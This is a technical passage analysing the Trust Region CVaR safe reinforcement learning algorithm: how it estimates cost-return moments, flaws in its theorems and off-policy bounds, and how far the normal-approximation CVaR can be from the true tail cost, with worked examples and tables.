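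Both coefficients grow as σ shrinks, so policies with steady costs are the most sensitive. If a robot incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step and γ = 0.99, then J_C is 10, J_S is 100 and the variance is zero. If the cost-value network is 5% too low everywhere, the formula for J_S gives 95 and the estimated variance is −5. If it is 5% too high, J_S is 105, the standard deviation is 2.2 and the estimated tail cost at α = 0.125 is 13.7, although every episode costs exactly 10. J_C is correct in both cases because it comes from observed costs.

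Negative variances can also result from the form of the approximation. Tamar and colleagues fitted a straight line to the mean and a parabola to the second moment on a chain of 30 states, and the estimated variance was negative in the last two. They fixed this by requiring the second moment to be at least the squared mean. TRC's softplus output is a weaker constraint, since it keeps the square value above zero but not necessarily above V_C². Tang and colleagues apply softplus to the variance itself, which rules out negative values.

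TRC uses the same learning rate for both networks, which was the favourable case in Sherstan and colleagues' experiments. However, its two losses have different gradients, so one network can still lag behind the other.

A program can't take the square root of a negative variance, so the variance estimate needs a minimum value. A very small minimum almost reduces the constraint to a limit on the mean. It can also produce huge gradients, since the gradient of the standard deviation contains 1/σ.

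This subtraction problem is small for policies whose costs are mostly zero. If the cost is L with probability p and zero otherwise, J_S is only 1/(1−p) times the variance, so with p = 0.05, a 1% error in J_S changes the variance by about 1.05%. The difficulty with these policies is that the data may contain too few costly episodes.

### Costly episodes that a batch misses

Suppose L = 20 and p = 0.05. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 4.36, so with exact moments the normal formula gives 8.65 at α = 0.1. If the algorithm instead averages C and C² over 20 episodes, the result depends on how many of them happen to be costly:

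| Costly episodes out of 20 | Probability | Estimated tail cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | 8.65 |
| 2 | 19% | 12.5 |

More than a third of such batches would make the policy look perfectly safe. The errors in the two moments don't cancel, because a missing costly episode lowers both. They also don't average out across batches, because the square root grows more slowly as the variance rises, so the average estimated standard deviation is 3.33, about a quarter below the true value. Learned networks retain some information from earlier batches, which reduces the effect, but each batch without a costly episode lowers their predictions.

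Off-policy TRC collects 1,000 new steps before each update, and J_C and J_S come from these steps alone. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, that is a single episode with a single layout. Kim and Oh acknowledge that the approximation error grows as the amount of new data falls, and they tested three amounts on the point-robot task:

| New steps per update | Violations per step | Total violations in training |
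|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0016 | 42,945 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 45,238 |
| 2,000 | 0.0006 | 39,407 |

The violation rate falls with more new data, which fits their explanation, but the total has no steady trend. The test also can't isolate the effect of the moment estimates' quality, because collecting more steps per update means fewer updates.

Very large single costs make the second moment even harder to learn. Sherstan and colleagues suggest that estimating it may not be feasible for a simulated helicopter that receives a reward of minus one million for a crash. TRC's Jackal task has a milder version of the problem, since a contact with 500 steps remaining adds 500 to the cost, which alone contributes 250,000 to the square before discounting.

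### Discounted costs and episode totals

Even perfectly learned moments may not describe the quantity that matters in a safety test. TRC's critics learn the moments of the discounted sum of a soft cost, which rises smoothly as the robot approaches a hazard and equals 0.5 at the boundary. In the evaluation, Kim and Oh count violations over the whole episode without discounting, so a near miss adds to the learned moments but not to the count.

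Discounting changes the spread of the cost return as well as its average. Suppose every episode of 1,000 steps contains 25 costly steps, each with a cost of 1, and these come at the start of half the episodes and at the end of the others. The undiscounted total is always 25, so its standard deviation is zero. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is 22.2 when the costs come at the start and about 0.001 when they come at the end, so its mean and standard deviation are both 11.1. The normal formula would then add a large margin for risk even though the episode totals don't vary.

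The error can also be in the opposite direction. *An inequality for variances of the discounted rewards* (2009) compares discounting by weights with stopping the process at a random time. Both give the same expected total, but the weighted sum has the smaller variance. For example, a robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of exactly 100 when γ = 0.99. If each step instead has a 1% chance of being the last, the undiscounted total also averages 100, but its standard deviation is 99.5.

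Yang and colleagues convert the limit on the episode total into an approximate limit on the discounted sum. The conversion puts the limit on the right scale, but it can't correct the standard deviation, which may be too large for one policy and too small for another.

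## Predicting both moments for a policy not yet run

TRC uses surrogates to predict J_C and J_S for each candidate policy. The surrogate for J_C comes from CPO. Kim and Oh derived a matching surrogate for J_S and a bound on the error in the resulting tail cost.

### Two ways to weight time

J_C is 1/(1−γ) times the average step cost under the discounted state distribution d_π, which gives a visit at time t the weight (1−γ)γᵗ. For J_S, Kim and Oh introduce a doubly discounted distribution, which replaces γ with γ²:

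d⁽²⁾_π(s) = (1−γ²) · Σ γ²ᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

where the sum runs over all times t from 0 onwards. The earlier formula for J_S is an average under this distribution:

J_S(π) = (1/(1−γ²)) · E[c² + 2γc·V_C(s′)], with s from d⁽²⁾_π

The formula for J_S comes from expanding (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)². Each step contributes its own squared cost, γ²ᵗcₜ², and each pair of steps contributes twice the product of their discounted costs. If we group the pairs by their earlier step, the step at time t contributes 2γ²ᵗ·γcₜ times the discounted cost from the next step onward, which has mean V_C(s′).

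In the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, the robot reaches the edge of the hazard at time 1 with probability 0.2, which contributes 0.81 × 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.308. It is inside the hazard at time 2 with probability 0.1, which contributes 0.656 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.066. The sum is 0.373, the same J_S as before.

Squaring the discount puts more weight on early states. With γ = 0.99, the average visit occurs at step 99 under d_π and step 49 under d⁽²⁾_π. A state visited at step 200 has 13% of the starting state's weight in J_C and 1.8% in J_S.

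### The surrogate for the expected square

The square advantage A_S(s, a) is the expected square of the cost return after action a in state s, minus the square value S_C(s). A corollary in Kim and Oh's appendix leads to an exact identity for the change in J_S:

J_S(π′) − J_S(π) = (1/(1−γ²)) · E[A_S(s, a) + 2γc·(V′_C(s′) − V_C(s′))], with s from d⁽²⁾_π′ and a from π′

Here V′_C is the cost value of the new policy. The corresponding identity for J_C contains only an advantage. The extra term arises because the formula for J_S contains V_C, which also changes with the policy.

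The surrogate takes its states from the old policy and leaves out the extra term:

Ĵ_S(π′) = J_S(π) + (1/(1−γ²)) · E[(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) · A_S(s, a)], with s from d⁽²⁾_π and a from π

Some electronic copies of the TRC paper show d_π instead of d⁽²⁾_π in this definition. This is a misprint or a conversion error, because Theorem 1 of the same paper and the later off-policy paper both use the doubly discounted distribution. An implementation that used d_π would still get the right value at π′ = π, where the expected advantage is zero in every state, but its gradient would be wrong. With γ = 0.99, the first step would have half its proper weight, and a step at time 200 nearly four times its proper weight.

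### Theorem 1: how far the square can rise

Theorem 1 states that

J_S(π′) ≤ Ĵ_S(π′) + (2ε_S/(1−γ²)) · D

ε_S = (γ²/(1−γ²)) · max E[A_S(s, a)] + (2γ·max V_C/(1−γ)) · E[c]

where D is the largest total variation distance between π and π′ in any state. The maximum of E[A_S] is over states, with actions from π′. E[c] is the average step cost, with states from d⁽²⁾_π and actions from π′.

The term with A_S covers the change in which states the robot visits. Kim and Oh show by matrix algebra that the total variation distance between the two doubly discounted distributions is at most Dγ²/(1−γ²). A more intuitive way to get the same bound is to run both policies side by side and have them make the same random choices whenever possible. They choose different actions with probability at most D at each step, so they have separated by time t with probability at most tD. Averaging tD over t with weights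 (1−γ²)γ²ᵗ gives the bound, which is about 49D when γ = 0.99. For the ordinary discounted distribution, the same argument gives 99D.

The term with V_C covers the change in cost value. At any state, V′_C and V_C differ because the policies choose different actions now and because their values differ at the next state. The second difference is multiplied by γ, so solving the recursion gives

max |V′_C − V_C| ≤ 2·max V_C·D/(1−γ)

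Multiplying this bound by 2γc and adding the effect of the shift in states gives the theorem.

The bound on the change in cost value is incorrect when costs are rare. The effect of taking an action more often depends on its Q_C, but the proof replaces the largest Q_C with the largest V_C. If the policy rarely takes the costly action, the largest V_C can be far smaller than the largest Q_C.

Suppose a robot has a single state and two actions, a risky one that costs 1 and a safe one that costs 0. It takes the risky action with probability p at every step, so V_C = p/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, raising p from 0.001 to 0.002 raises V_C from 0.1 to 0.2, but the printed bound allows a change of only 0.02. Theorem 1 also fails, because J_S rises by 0.080, while the surrogate's prediction of 0.060 plus the penalty of 0.010 is 0.070.

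Using the largest Q_C instead of the largest V_C repairs this step. The proof also omits a smaller term, proportional to D², for the change in cost value at the newly visited states. Finally, it needs the maximum of |E[A_S]| rather than of E[A_S], because the expected advantage can be negative in every state.

### Theorem 2: from two moments to the tail cost

Theorem 2 combines Theorem 1 with Achiam and colleagues' bound on J_C. If μ′ and σ′ are the new policy's true mean and standard deviation, and k is the normal coefficient, it reads

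μ′ + kσ′ ≤ Ĵ_C + k√(Ĵ_S − Ĵ_C²) + (2/(1−γ)) · [γε_C/(1−γ) + k·ε_CVaR/((1+γ)σ′)] · D

where Ĵ_C is the surrogate for the mean, ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage over all states, and

ε_CVaR = ε_S + (2γ(1+γ)/(1−γ)) · ε_C · (Ĵ_C − γε_C·D/(1−γ)²)

The proof has three steps:

1. J_C(π′) differs from Ĵ_C by at most e = 2γε_C·D/(1−γ)². This bounds the error in the mean.
2. The variance is J_S − J_C², so the true variance exceeds the predicted one most when J_S is higher than predicted and J_C is lower. Theorem 1 limits the error in J_S, and the error in the squared mean is at most Ĵ_C² − (Ĵ_C − e)² = 2eĴ_C − e².
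3. For two variances A and B, √A − √B = (A − B)/(√A + √B). Dropping √B from the denominator turns the bound on the variance into a bound on the standard deviation, with 1/σ′ in front.

ε_C also needs an absolute value, which Achiam and colleagues include. Without it, a policy that lowers the expected cost in every state would have a negative ε_C, and the lower bound on its mean would be above the upper bound. The second step also fails if e is larger than Ĵ_C. Keeping 2eĴ_C and dropping −e² fixes this.

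Dividing by σ′ can make the penalty very large when costs are nearly constant, including when they are nearly always zero. The inequality √A − √B ≤ √(A − B), for A ≥ B, avoids the division, but the resulting penalty shrinks only with the square root of D.

The penalty is large even without this problem. With γ = 0.99, ε_C = 0.01 and D = 0.022, the mean's part of the penalty is 4.4, which exceeds the limit of 2.5 on the whole tail cost.

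### From theorem to update

Like TRPO and CPO, TRC drops the penalty and limits the average KL divergence instead. The problem at each update is then

maximise the reward surrogate, subject to Ĵ_C + k√(Ĵ_S − Ĵ_C²) ≤ d/(1−γ) and average KL divergence ≤ δ

TRC solves this problem with the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO, with v = J_C + kσ − d/(1−γ) as the current violation. The constraint gradient is

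b = ∇J_C + (k/2σ)·(∇J_S − 2J_C·∇J_C)

where ∇J_C and ∇J_S are the gradients of the two surrogates at the current policy. The earlier policy with J_C = 1 and J_S = 2, for example, has a violation of 0.15 at α = 0.125. If no policy in the trust region can lower the tail cost by that much, according to the linear approximation, TRC takes CPO's recovery step with this b.

Oh ends the update with a line search that the TRC paper does not mention. Schulman and colleagues use one in TRPO because a step that satisfies the approximate KL limit can violate the real one or fail to improve the objective. In TRC, a line search could also check the tail constraint without linearizing it, but the check would still rely on the surrogates.

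The linear approximation is cautious in that it never underestimates the standard deviation, because √(J_S − J_C²) is a concave function of the two moments. Suppose a single decision gives a cost return of 20 with probability p = 0.0005 and zero otherwise. At α = 0.1, the estimated tail cost is 0.79. With a limit of 2.5, the linear constraint lets p rise to 0.0026, while the normal formula would allow 0.0047. The surrogates are linear in the action probabilities but not in the parameters of the neural network, so this caution does not fully carry over to a real update.

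In the same example, the 1/σ in the gradient makes kσ increase 39 times as fast as the mean when p rises slightly from 0.0005, and this ratio grows without limit as p approaches zero. The recovery step has a fixed length in KL divergence, so the large gradient affects only its direction, which then depends almost entirely on the estimated variance.

### The cost already incurred

Dropping the penalty is more harmful for J_S than for J_C. The penalty for J_C is proportional to ε_C times D, and ε_C shrinks as π′ approaches π, so the surrogate has the right gradient. The part of ε_S that covers the change in cost value doesn't shrink this way, so the surrogate for J_S has the wrong gradient, even with perfect critics and unlimited data.

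An action's effect on the square of an episode's total cost depends on the cost already incurred. Raising the total from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the square, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds 11. But A_S only includes costs from the current step onwards, so the gradient of the surrogate leaves out the contribution of 2γᵗ·P·A_C(s, a), where P is the discounted cost before time t.

This matters because the constraint subtracts the squared mean. In b, ∇J_C has weight 1 − kJ_C/σ and ∇J_S has weight k/(2σ), the same weights that the moment errors had in the estimated tail cost. For the policy with J_C = 1 and σ = 1, these weights are −0.65 and 0.82. Since the weight on ∇J_C is negative, only the ∇J_S term can penalise a policy for higher costs. If ∇J_S is too small, the constraint can favour higher costs.

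The one-state robot shows how this can happen. Its mean is p/(1−γ) and its variance is p(1−p)/(1−γ²). The variance rises with p until p = 0.5, but according to the surrogates it starts to fall at p = (1−γ)/2, which is 0.005 when γ = 0.99. The table gives the rate at which μ + kσ changes at α = 0.125, for each increase of 0.001 in p:

| Probability p of the risky action | Mean cost return | True change | Change according to the surrogates |
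|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | +0.284 | +0.248 |
| 0.01 | 1 | +0.157 | +0.041 |
| 0.025 | 2.5 | +0.136 | −0.050 |

At p = 0.025, the estimated tail cost is 4.32, above the limit of 2.5. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, TRC takes the recovery step, which here makes the robot choose the risky action more often.

The example is extreme because the costs of different steps are independent, which keeps the standard deviation small compared with the mean. If a single early decision determines the whole cost, as in the example with a cost return of 20, no cost comes before the decision and the surrogate's gradient is exact. Robots in hazard fields fall between these cases, since they can enter several hazards in an episode and stay in each one for several steps. Kim and Oh's trained policies met their limits, so the error did not prevent learning there, but their experiments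 do not measure the gradient separately.

### What guarantee survives

Kim and Oh use the normal assumption only once in the proof of Theorem 2, to replace CVaR with μ + kσ. The rest of the proof involves only means and variances. With the corrections above, the theorem therefore bounds μ + kσ for any cost distribution with nonzero variance, at least when the number of states is finite, as the proofs assume.

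This bound doesn't apply to the implemented update, which has no penalty, uses linear and quadratic approximations, and takes its advantages from learned critics. TRC also updates the critics after the policy, so the critics used to compute each set of advantages were last trained on data from an earlier policy.

The KL limit is also weaker than the theorem requires, because it applies to an average over states, while D is a maximum. An average of 0.001 allows a KL divergence of 1 in states that account for 0.1% of visits. The average would be enough to bound the shift in visited states, since Kim and Oh's proof uses an average there before replacing it with the maximum. But the bound on the change in cost value needs the maximum, because it has to hold at every next state.

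CPO has a worst-case bound, though a very loose one, for its surrogate problem with an average KL limit. Theorem 2 gives no such bound for TRC. The argument for TRC's update is that the approximations are good when steps are small. This is reasonable for the mean but can fail for the variance, as the one-state robot shows.

### Surrogates from old data

TRC discards its data after each update. The off-policy version stores 50,000 steps in a replay buffer and adds 1,000 new ones per update, so the buffer covers about 50 successive policies. Most of its updates use 5,000 steps sampled from the buffer. Let μ now stand for the behaviour policy, the mixture of older policies that collected the data. Kim and Oh define the surrogates

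Ĵ_C(π′) = J_C(π) + (1/(1−γ)) · E[(π′(a|s)/μ(a|s)) · A_C(s, a)], with s from d_μ and a from μ

Ĵ_S(π′) = J_S(π) + (1/(1−γ²)) · E[(π′(a|s)/μ(a|s)) · A_S(s, a)], with s from d⁽²⁾_μ and a from μ

The advantages are still those of the current policy π, and J_C(π) and J_S(π) still come from the new steps alone. To compute the ratio, the algorithm stores the probability of each action when the robot takes it.

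The states still come from the wrong policy, but the resulting error in J_C is a product of two distances. Write D(μ, π′) and D(π, π′) for the largest total variation distances in any state, and ε_C for the largest absolute cost advantage of any action. The error equals 1/(1−γ) times the sum over states of

(d_π′(s) − d_μ(s)) · E[A_C(s, a)], with a from π′

The distance between the two state distributions is at most γ/(1−γ) times D(μ, π′). The expected advantage is zero for π itself, so for π′ it is at most 2ε_C times D(π, π′). Together these give

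|J_C(π′) − Ĵ_C(π′)| ≤ (4ε_Cγ/(1−γ)²) · D(μ, π′) · D(π, π′)

Old data therefore does little harm when the update is small. If μ is 0.2 away from π′ but π is only 0.01 away from π′, the product of the two distances is 0.002.

Kim and Oh state a bound of the same kind for J_S:

|J_S(π′) − Ĵ_S(π′)| ≤ (2ε_Sγ²/(1−γ²)²) · D(μ, π′) · D(π, π′)

where ε_S is now the largest absolute square advantage. This bound can't be right in general, because it ignores the change in V_C. Suppose the one-state robot's current policy has p = 0.01 and all the data happens to come from the candidate policy, with p = 0.02. Then D(μ, π′) is zero, so both surrogates should be exact. The surrogate for J_C correctly gives 2. The surrogate for J_S gives 2.99, but the true value is 4.98. The predicted variance is 2.99 − 2², which is negative.

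The off-policy bound on the tail cost adds a penalty proportional to the same product of distances. To turn an error in the variance into an error in the standard deviation, the derivation in Kim and Oh divides by the estimated tail cost instead of the sum of the two standard deviations. This is valid only if the tail cost is no larger than that sum. For a robot with a mean cost of 10 and almost no variation, the tail cost is about 10 and the sum is close to zero, so the printed penalty is far too small. This substitution is the only reason the formula seems to avoid the 1/σ problem of Theorem 2.

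Kim and Oh suggest reducing the penalty by shortening the time between actions, since each action then has less effect on the state. This helps if γ stays the same, although the horizon then covers fewer seconds. If γ rises to keep the horizon the same in seconds, halving the time step quadruples 1/(1−γ)², which more than cancels the benefit of halving the advantages.

### A trust region that shrinks

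Off-policy TRC again drops the penalty and limits a KL divergence, but the limit now depends on how far the current policy is from the data. Let K be the average KL divergence from μ to π, and x the one from π to π′. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so D(μ, π′) is at most D(μ, π) + D(π, π′). Converting each distance with Pinsker's inequality shows that the product of distances stays below δ/2 if

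x + √(Kx) ≤ δ

Solving for x gives the adaptive trust region

x ≤ δ − δ_old, with δ_old = √(K(δ + K/4)) − K/2

The algorithm applies this rule to averages over states, while the error bounds use maxima, so it limits the product only approximately. With Kim and Oh's δ of 0.001, the rule gives:

| KL divergence K from the buffer to the current policy | Allowed KL divergence x for the update | Step length compared with K = 0 |
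|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.00038 | 62% |
| 0.01 | 0.000084 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 0.0000098 | 10% |

The region never shrinks to zero, and the steps can grow again if K falls as new data replaces old data in the buffer. Until then, the recovery step is shorter too. At K = 0.01, a policy that violates its limit can lower its estimated tail cost by only 29% as much per update as it could at K = 0.

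Kim and Oh compared off-policy TRC with a variant that treated old data as if the current policy had collected it. The variant violated the constraint more often, which they attribute to errors from the data mismatch. This result supports correcting for old data, but it doesn't separate the effect of the surrogates from that of the adaptive trust region, because the variant used the original TRC update.

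Sampling more data from the buffer for each update also reduced violations on the point-robot task. When the sample grew from 2,000 to 10,000 steps, total violations during training fell from 85,211 to 27,951, but the final reward also fell, from 17.1 to 14.6. Kim and Oh attribute the drop in violations to a more accurate update direction. The size of the buffer mattered less. Violations fell from 52,788 to 45,238 when it grew from 20,000 to 50,000 stored steps, and stayed about the same at 100,000.

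### The error that remains at zero distance

Both papers describe their results as upper bounds on CVaR, which is true only if the cost return is normal. In general, the error in the predicted tail cost has two parts:

CVaR(π′) − prediction = [CVaR(π′) − (μ′ + kσ′)] + [(μ′ + kσ′) − prediction]

The difference between μ′ + kσ′ and the prediction comes from estimating one policy's moments with another policy's data. Smaller steps, larger samples and better surrogates can reduce it, and it is zero when π′ = π and the moments are exact.

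The difference between CVaR and μ′ + kσ′ depends only on the shape of the new policy's cost distribution. For the three-state chain, the two theorems' penalties are zero when the policy stays the same, so the supposed upper bound on CVaR equals the earlier estimate of 1.23, which is below the true value of 1.71.

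## How wrong the normal formula can be when mean and variance are known

If μ and σ are known exactly but nothing else is known about the cost return, the CVaR at α = 0.1 can be anything from just above μ to μ + 3σ. The formula always gives μ + 1.755σ, so it can underestimate the safety cost, as Yang and colleagues warn, but it can also overestimate it. The errors below are calculated for assumed distributions, not measured on trained policies.

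### The largest tail cost that two moments allow

CVaR is a weighted average of episode costs. Let W be 1/α for an episode in the worst α share and 0 for any other episode. (If several episodes tie at the threshold, they share the remaining weight.) Then CVaR is E[W·C], and since W has mean 1,

CVaR_α(C) − μ = E[W·C] − E[W]·E[C] = Cov(W, C)

A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The mean of W² is 1/α, so the variance of W is 1/α − 1, which gives

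CVaR_α(C) ≤ μ + σ√((1−α)/α)

The two sides are equal only if C is a linear function of W, in which case C takes just two values: μ + σ√((1−α)/α) with probability α, and μ − σ√(α/(1−α)) otherwise. For the earlier policy with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8, the worst case at α = 0.125 is a cost of 3.12 in an eighth of the episodes and 0.70 in the rest. The CVaR is then 3.12, which is above the limit of 2.5, while the formula gives 2.32, which is below it.

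This bound comes from research on investment portfolios. Chen, He and Zhang solved the worst-case problem analytically for both CVaR and value at risk in *Tight Bounds for Some Risk Measures, with Applications to Robust Portfolio Selection* (2011). *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (Li, 2016) credits the CVaR result to them and to *Tractable Robust Expected Utility and Risk Models for Portfolio Optimization* (Natarajan, Sim and Uichanco, 2008), which uses only the mean, covariance and range of returns, without assuming they are normal. The covariance argument above is a special case of a short proof for a much wider class of risk measures in *Extremal cases of distortion risk measures with partial information* (Zhao, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2024).

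CVaR is at least μ, the lower limit Zhao and colleagues give, because W is never smaller for a costlier episode and so the covariance can't be negative. Only a constant cost has a CVaR of exactly μ, but a cost with any standard deviation can come arbitrarily close if nearly all of its variance comes from very rare episodes. Suppose one episode in a million lies 1,000 standard deviations above the mean and all the others have the same cost. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is only μ + 0.009σ.

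### Does a more realistic shape help?

Ruling out the artificial-looking two-valued worst case lowers the coefficient only slightly. For distributions with a single peak, Zhao and colleagues give a sharp coefficient of √(8/(9α) − 1) when α is at most 0.5. At α = 0.1 this is 2.81, compared with 3 for all distributions. One distribution that reaches 2.81 has zero cost in 85% of episodes and a cost spread evenly between zero and some maximum in the other 15%. A careful robot could easily have costs like these, and the normal formula is 33% too low for them.

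Assuming symmetry lowers the coefficient more, to 2.24 at α = 0.1, or to 2.11 if the distribution also has a single peak. However, a non-negative cost can't be symmetric if more than half of the episodes, but not all, have zero cost.

Knowing the skewness and kurtosis as well as the mean and variance narrows the range of possible tail values but doesn't determine the exact value. Skewness measures asymmetry, and kurtosis reflects how much of the spread comes from extremes. *New bounds for tail risk measures* (Carnero, León and Ñíguez, 2025) gives a bound that uses all four. At α = 0.01, a distribution with the same skewness and kurtosis as a normal has a value at risk at most 3.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.33 for the normal itself and a bound of 9.95 from the mean and variance alone.

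Carnero and colleagues also bound CVaR, by averaging the value-at-risk bound over all smaller tail masses. When only the mean and variance are known, this gives a coefficient of 6.22 at α = 0.1, about twice the sharp one. The result is loose because no single distribution reaches the value-at-risk bound at every tail mass.

### Costs that are never negative

Kim and Oh define costs as non-negative, which gives a second bound. The worst α share of episodes contributes α times the CVaR to the mean, and the other episodes contribute at least zero, so CVaR can't exceed μ/α. Together, the two bounds are

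CVaR_α(C) ≤ the smaller of μ/α and μ + σ√((1−α)/α)

At α = 0.1, μ/α is the smaller of the two bounds when σ is more than 3μ. The combined bound is also sharp, because for every μ and σ, some non-negative cost that takes only two values reaches it.

The combined bound limits how far the normal formula can fall below the true CVaR. At α = 0.1, the ratio of the formula to the bound is smallest when σ = 3μ, where the formula gives 6.26μ and the bound is 10μ. For non-negative costs, the formula therefore underestimates CVaR by at most 37%. For a general tail mass α, the smallest ratio is α + k√(α(1−α)).

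| Tail mass α | Normal coefficient k(α) | Largest possible coefficient | Largest underestimate for non-negative costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.271 | 1.732 | 20% |
| 0.125 (TRC) | 1.647 | 2.646 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 3 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 2.063 | 4.359 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2.665 | 9.950 | 72% |

The gap widens as the tail mass α shrinks, because the largest possible coefficient grows roughly like 1/√α while the normal coefficient grows much more slowly. If the formula gives 2.5 at α = 0.125, the true CVaR can be as high as 3.73. At α = 0.01, it can be as high as 9.1.

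Overestimates have no similar limit. At α = 0.1, the formula must be too high whenever σ is more than 5.13 times the mean, because it then exceeds μ/α. The error keeps growing as σ/μ increases.

These bounds also show what a limit on μ + kσ guarantees whatever the shape of the cost distribution. Li points out that the worst-case CVaR looks like a weighted mean-standard deviation measure. Conversely, any coefficient k is the worst-case coefficient for a tail mass of 1/(1+k²), which is 0.245 for k = 1.755. A constraint that uses this k for the worst 10% of episodes therefore guarantees only that the average cost of the worst 24.5% is within the limit.

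The worst case for value at risk has the same formula. With TRC's coefficient of 1.647, at most 27% of episodes can have a cost above μ + 1.647σ, whatever the distribution. Kim and Oh's rule for choosing α is meant to keep this share at 5%, which it does if the cost return is normal.

### Mostly zero costs

The simplest model of rare harm is a two-point cost, equal to L with probability p and to zero otherwise. Its mean is pL and its standard deviation is L√(p(1−p)). If p is at most α, the worst α share includes every costly episode and some free ones, so the CVaR is pL/α. If p is larger than α, the CVaR is L. With L = 1 and α = 0.1:

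| Probability p of a costly episode | Normal formula | True CVaR | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.01 | 5.6 times the true value |
| 0.01 | 0.185 | 0.1 | 85% too high |
| 0.037 | 0.37 | 0.37 | almost none |
| 0.05 | 0.432 | 0.5 | 14% too low |
| 0.1 | 0.626 | 1 | 37% too low |
| 0.2 | 0.902 | 1 | 10% too low |
| 0.245 | 1.00 | 1 | almost none |
| 0.5 | 1.377 | 1 | 38% too high |
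| 0.75 | 1.510 | 1 | 51% too high |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The error changes sign twice. The underestimate is largest at p = 0.1, where the costly episodes make up exactly the tail. This two-point cost is the worst case for its mean and standard deviation, and the 37% underestimate is the largest possible for any non-negative cost at this tail mass. Above p = 0.245, the formula's estimate exceeds L, the most any episode can cost.

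The weights explain this pattern. The normal formula is also a weighted average of costs, because σ² = E[(C − μ)·C] and so

μ + kσ = E[V·C], with V = 1 + k(C − μ)/σ

At α = 0.1, CVaR gives every episode in the tail a weight of 10. The formula's weight V is 1 for an episode at the mean and rises by 1.755 with each standard deviation above it, so it reaches 10 at 5.13 standard deviations. The formula therefore gives too little weight to tail episodes below that point and too much to those above it.

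When p = 0.1, a costly episode lies 3 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula gives it a weight of 6.26 instead of CVaR's 10. When p = 0.001, it lies 31.6 standard deviations above the mean and the formula gives it a weight of 56. Zero-cost episodes add nothing to either average, so dividing these weights by 10 gives the exact ratio of the formula's estimate to the true CVaR. At α = 0.01, CVaR gives tail episodes a weight of 100, and the formula's weight V reaches 100 only at 37 standard deviations above the mean, so rare extremes are much less likely to cause overestimates when the tail mass is small.

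What the error does to a policy depends on L. With a limit of 2.5 and α = 0.1, the highest allowed probabilities of a costly episode are:

| Cost L of a costly episode | Allowed by the true CVaR | Allowed by the normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0025 | 0.0002 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.0047 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0996 |

The formula is too lenient when L is between 2.5 and 6.8 and too strict when L is above 6.8. With γ = 0.99, an L of 6.8 corresponds to about seven consecutive steps inside a hazard at the start of an episode. So among policies that reach their limit with two-point costs, the formula wrongly accepts some that make short visits to a hazard and wrongly rejects some that make rare but very long ones. For example, a policy with L = 4 and p = 0.0996 passes although its CVaR is 3.98.

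### Skewed and heavy-tailed costs

The normal formula makes the same two kinds of error for continuous distributions. The next table compares it with the true CVaR. The uniform case follows directly from the integral definition, and the others use closed-form expressions that Norton and colleagues derived. The true coefficient is how many standard deviations the true CVaR is above the mean. The normal formula uses 1.755 at α = 0.1 and 2.665 at α = 0.01.

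| Cost distribution | True coefficient, α = 0.1 | Error of the formula | True coefficient, α = 0.01 | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from zero to a maximum | 1.56 | 6% too high | 1.71 | 28% too high |
| Exponential | 2.30 | 17% too low | 4.61 | 35% too low |
| Lognormal, log-scale deviation 1 | 2.21 | 15% too low | 6.28 | 51% too low |
| Pareto, index 3 | 2.00 | 7% too low | 6.31 | 45% too low |
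| Pareto, index 2.1 | 0.91 | 61% too high | 3.65 | 24% too low |

A Pareto cost has a minimum value m and exceeds any larger value x with probability (m/x)ᵃ, where a is the index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. The errors for index 3 look small partly because every episode costs at least m, which adds m to both the formula's estimate and the true CVaR. Subtracting m from every cost would raise the errors to 9% and 53%.

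The formula can be too high even when the cost has a heavy tail. The Pareto cost with index 2.1 has the heaviest tail in the table, yet the formula overestimates its CVaR by 61% at α = 0.1. An outcome of size x with a small probability q adds qx² to the expected square but only about qx/α to the CVaR, so very rare extremes raise σ much more than the CVaR. For this distribution, the worst thousandth of outcomes accounts for 72% of the expected square but only 9% of the CVaR at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the CVaR depends much more on these extremes, and the formula is too low.

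With an index of 2 or less, the variance is infinite and the formula gives no finite answer, although the CVaR is finite for any index above 1. This can't happen in the Safety Gym tasks. Discounting with γ = 0.99 keeps the cost return C below 100 there, so C² is at most 100·C, which gives

σ² ≤ μ(100 − μ)

With a mean cost of 1, the standard deviation is therefore at most 9.95. A maximum cost per step is enough to keep the variance finite in finite episodes, and with discounting it is also enough for tasks that never end.

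A cap can also change the sign of the error. Setting every cost above 100 to 100 in the Pareto example with index 2.1 and m = 1 affects only about 6 outcomes in 100,000, but it lowers σ from 4.17 to 2.18. At α = 0.1, the formula then gives 5.73 and the true CVaR is 5.66, an error of 1% instead of 61%. At α = 0.01, the formula is 53% too low instead of 24%. The cap hardly changes the CVaR at either tail mass, so almost all of the change in the error comes from σ.

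For any bounded cost that isn't constant, the formula overestimates the CVaR once α is small enough, because k(α) keeps growing as α shrinks while the CVaR can't exceed the maximum cost. This may happen only when α is extremely small. For the two-point cost with p = 0.1, it happens below about α = 0.0035.

### Two separate groups of episodes

Real costs may vary within groups as well as between them. In the earlier mixture of layouts, the cost return was normal within each layout with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its mean was 1 in easy layouts and 5 in hard ones. At α = 0.1, the error depends strongly on the share of hard layouts:

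| Share of hard layouts | Normal formula | True CVaR | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.91 | 1.89 | 2% too high |
| 5% | 2.82 | 3.31 | 15% too low |
| 10% | 3.57 | 5.00 | 29% too low |
| 25% | 5.08 | 5.29 | 4% too low |
| 50% | 6.55 | 5.42 | 21% too high |
| 75% | 7.08 | 5.48 | 29% too high |

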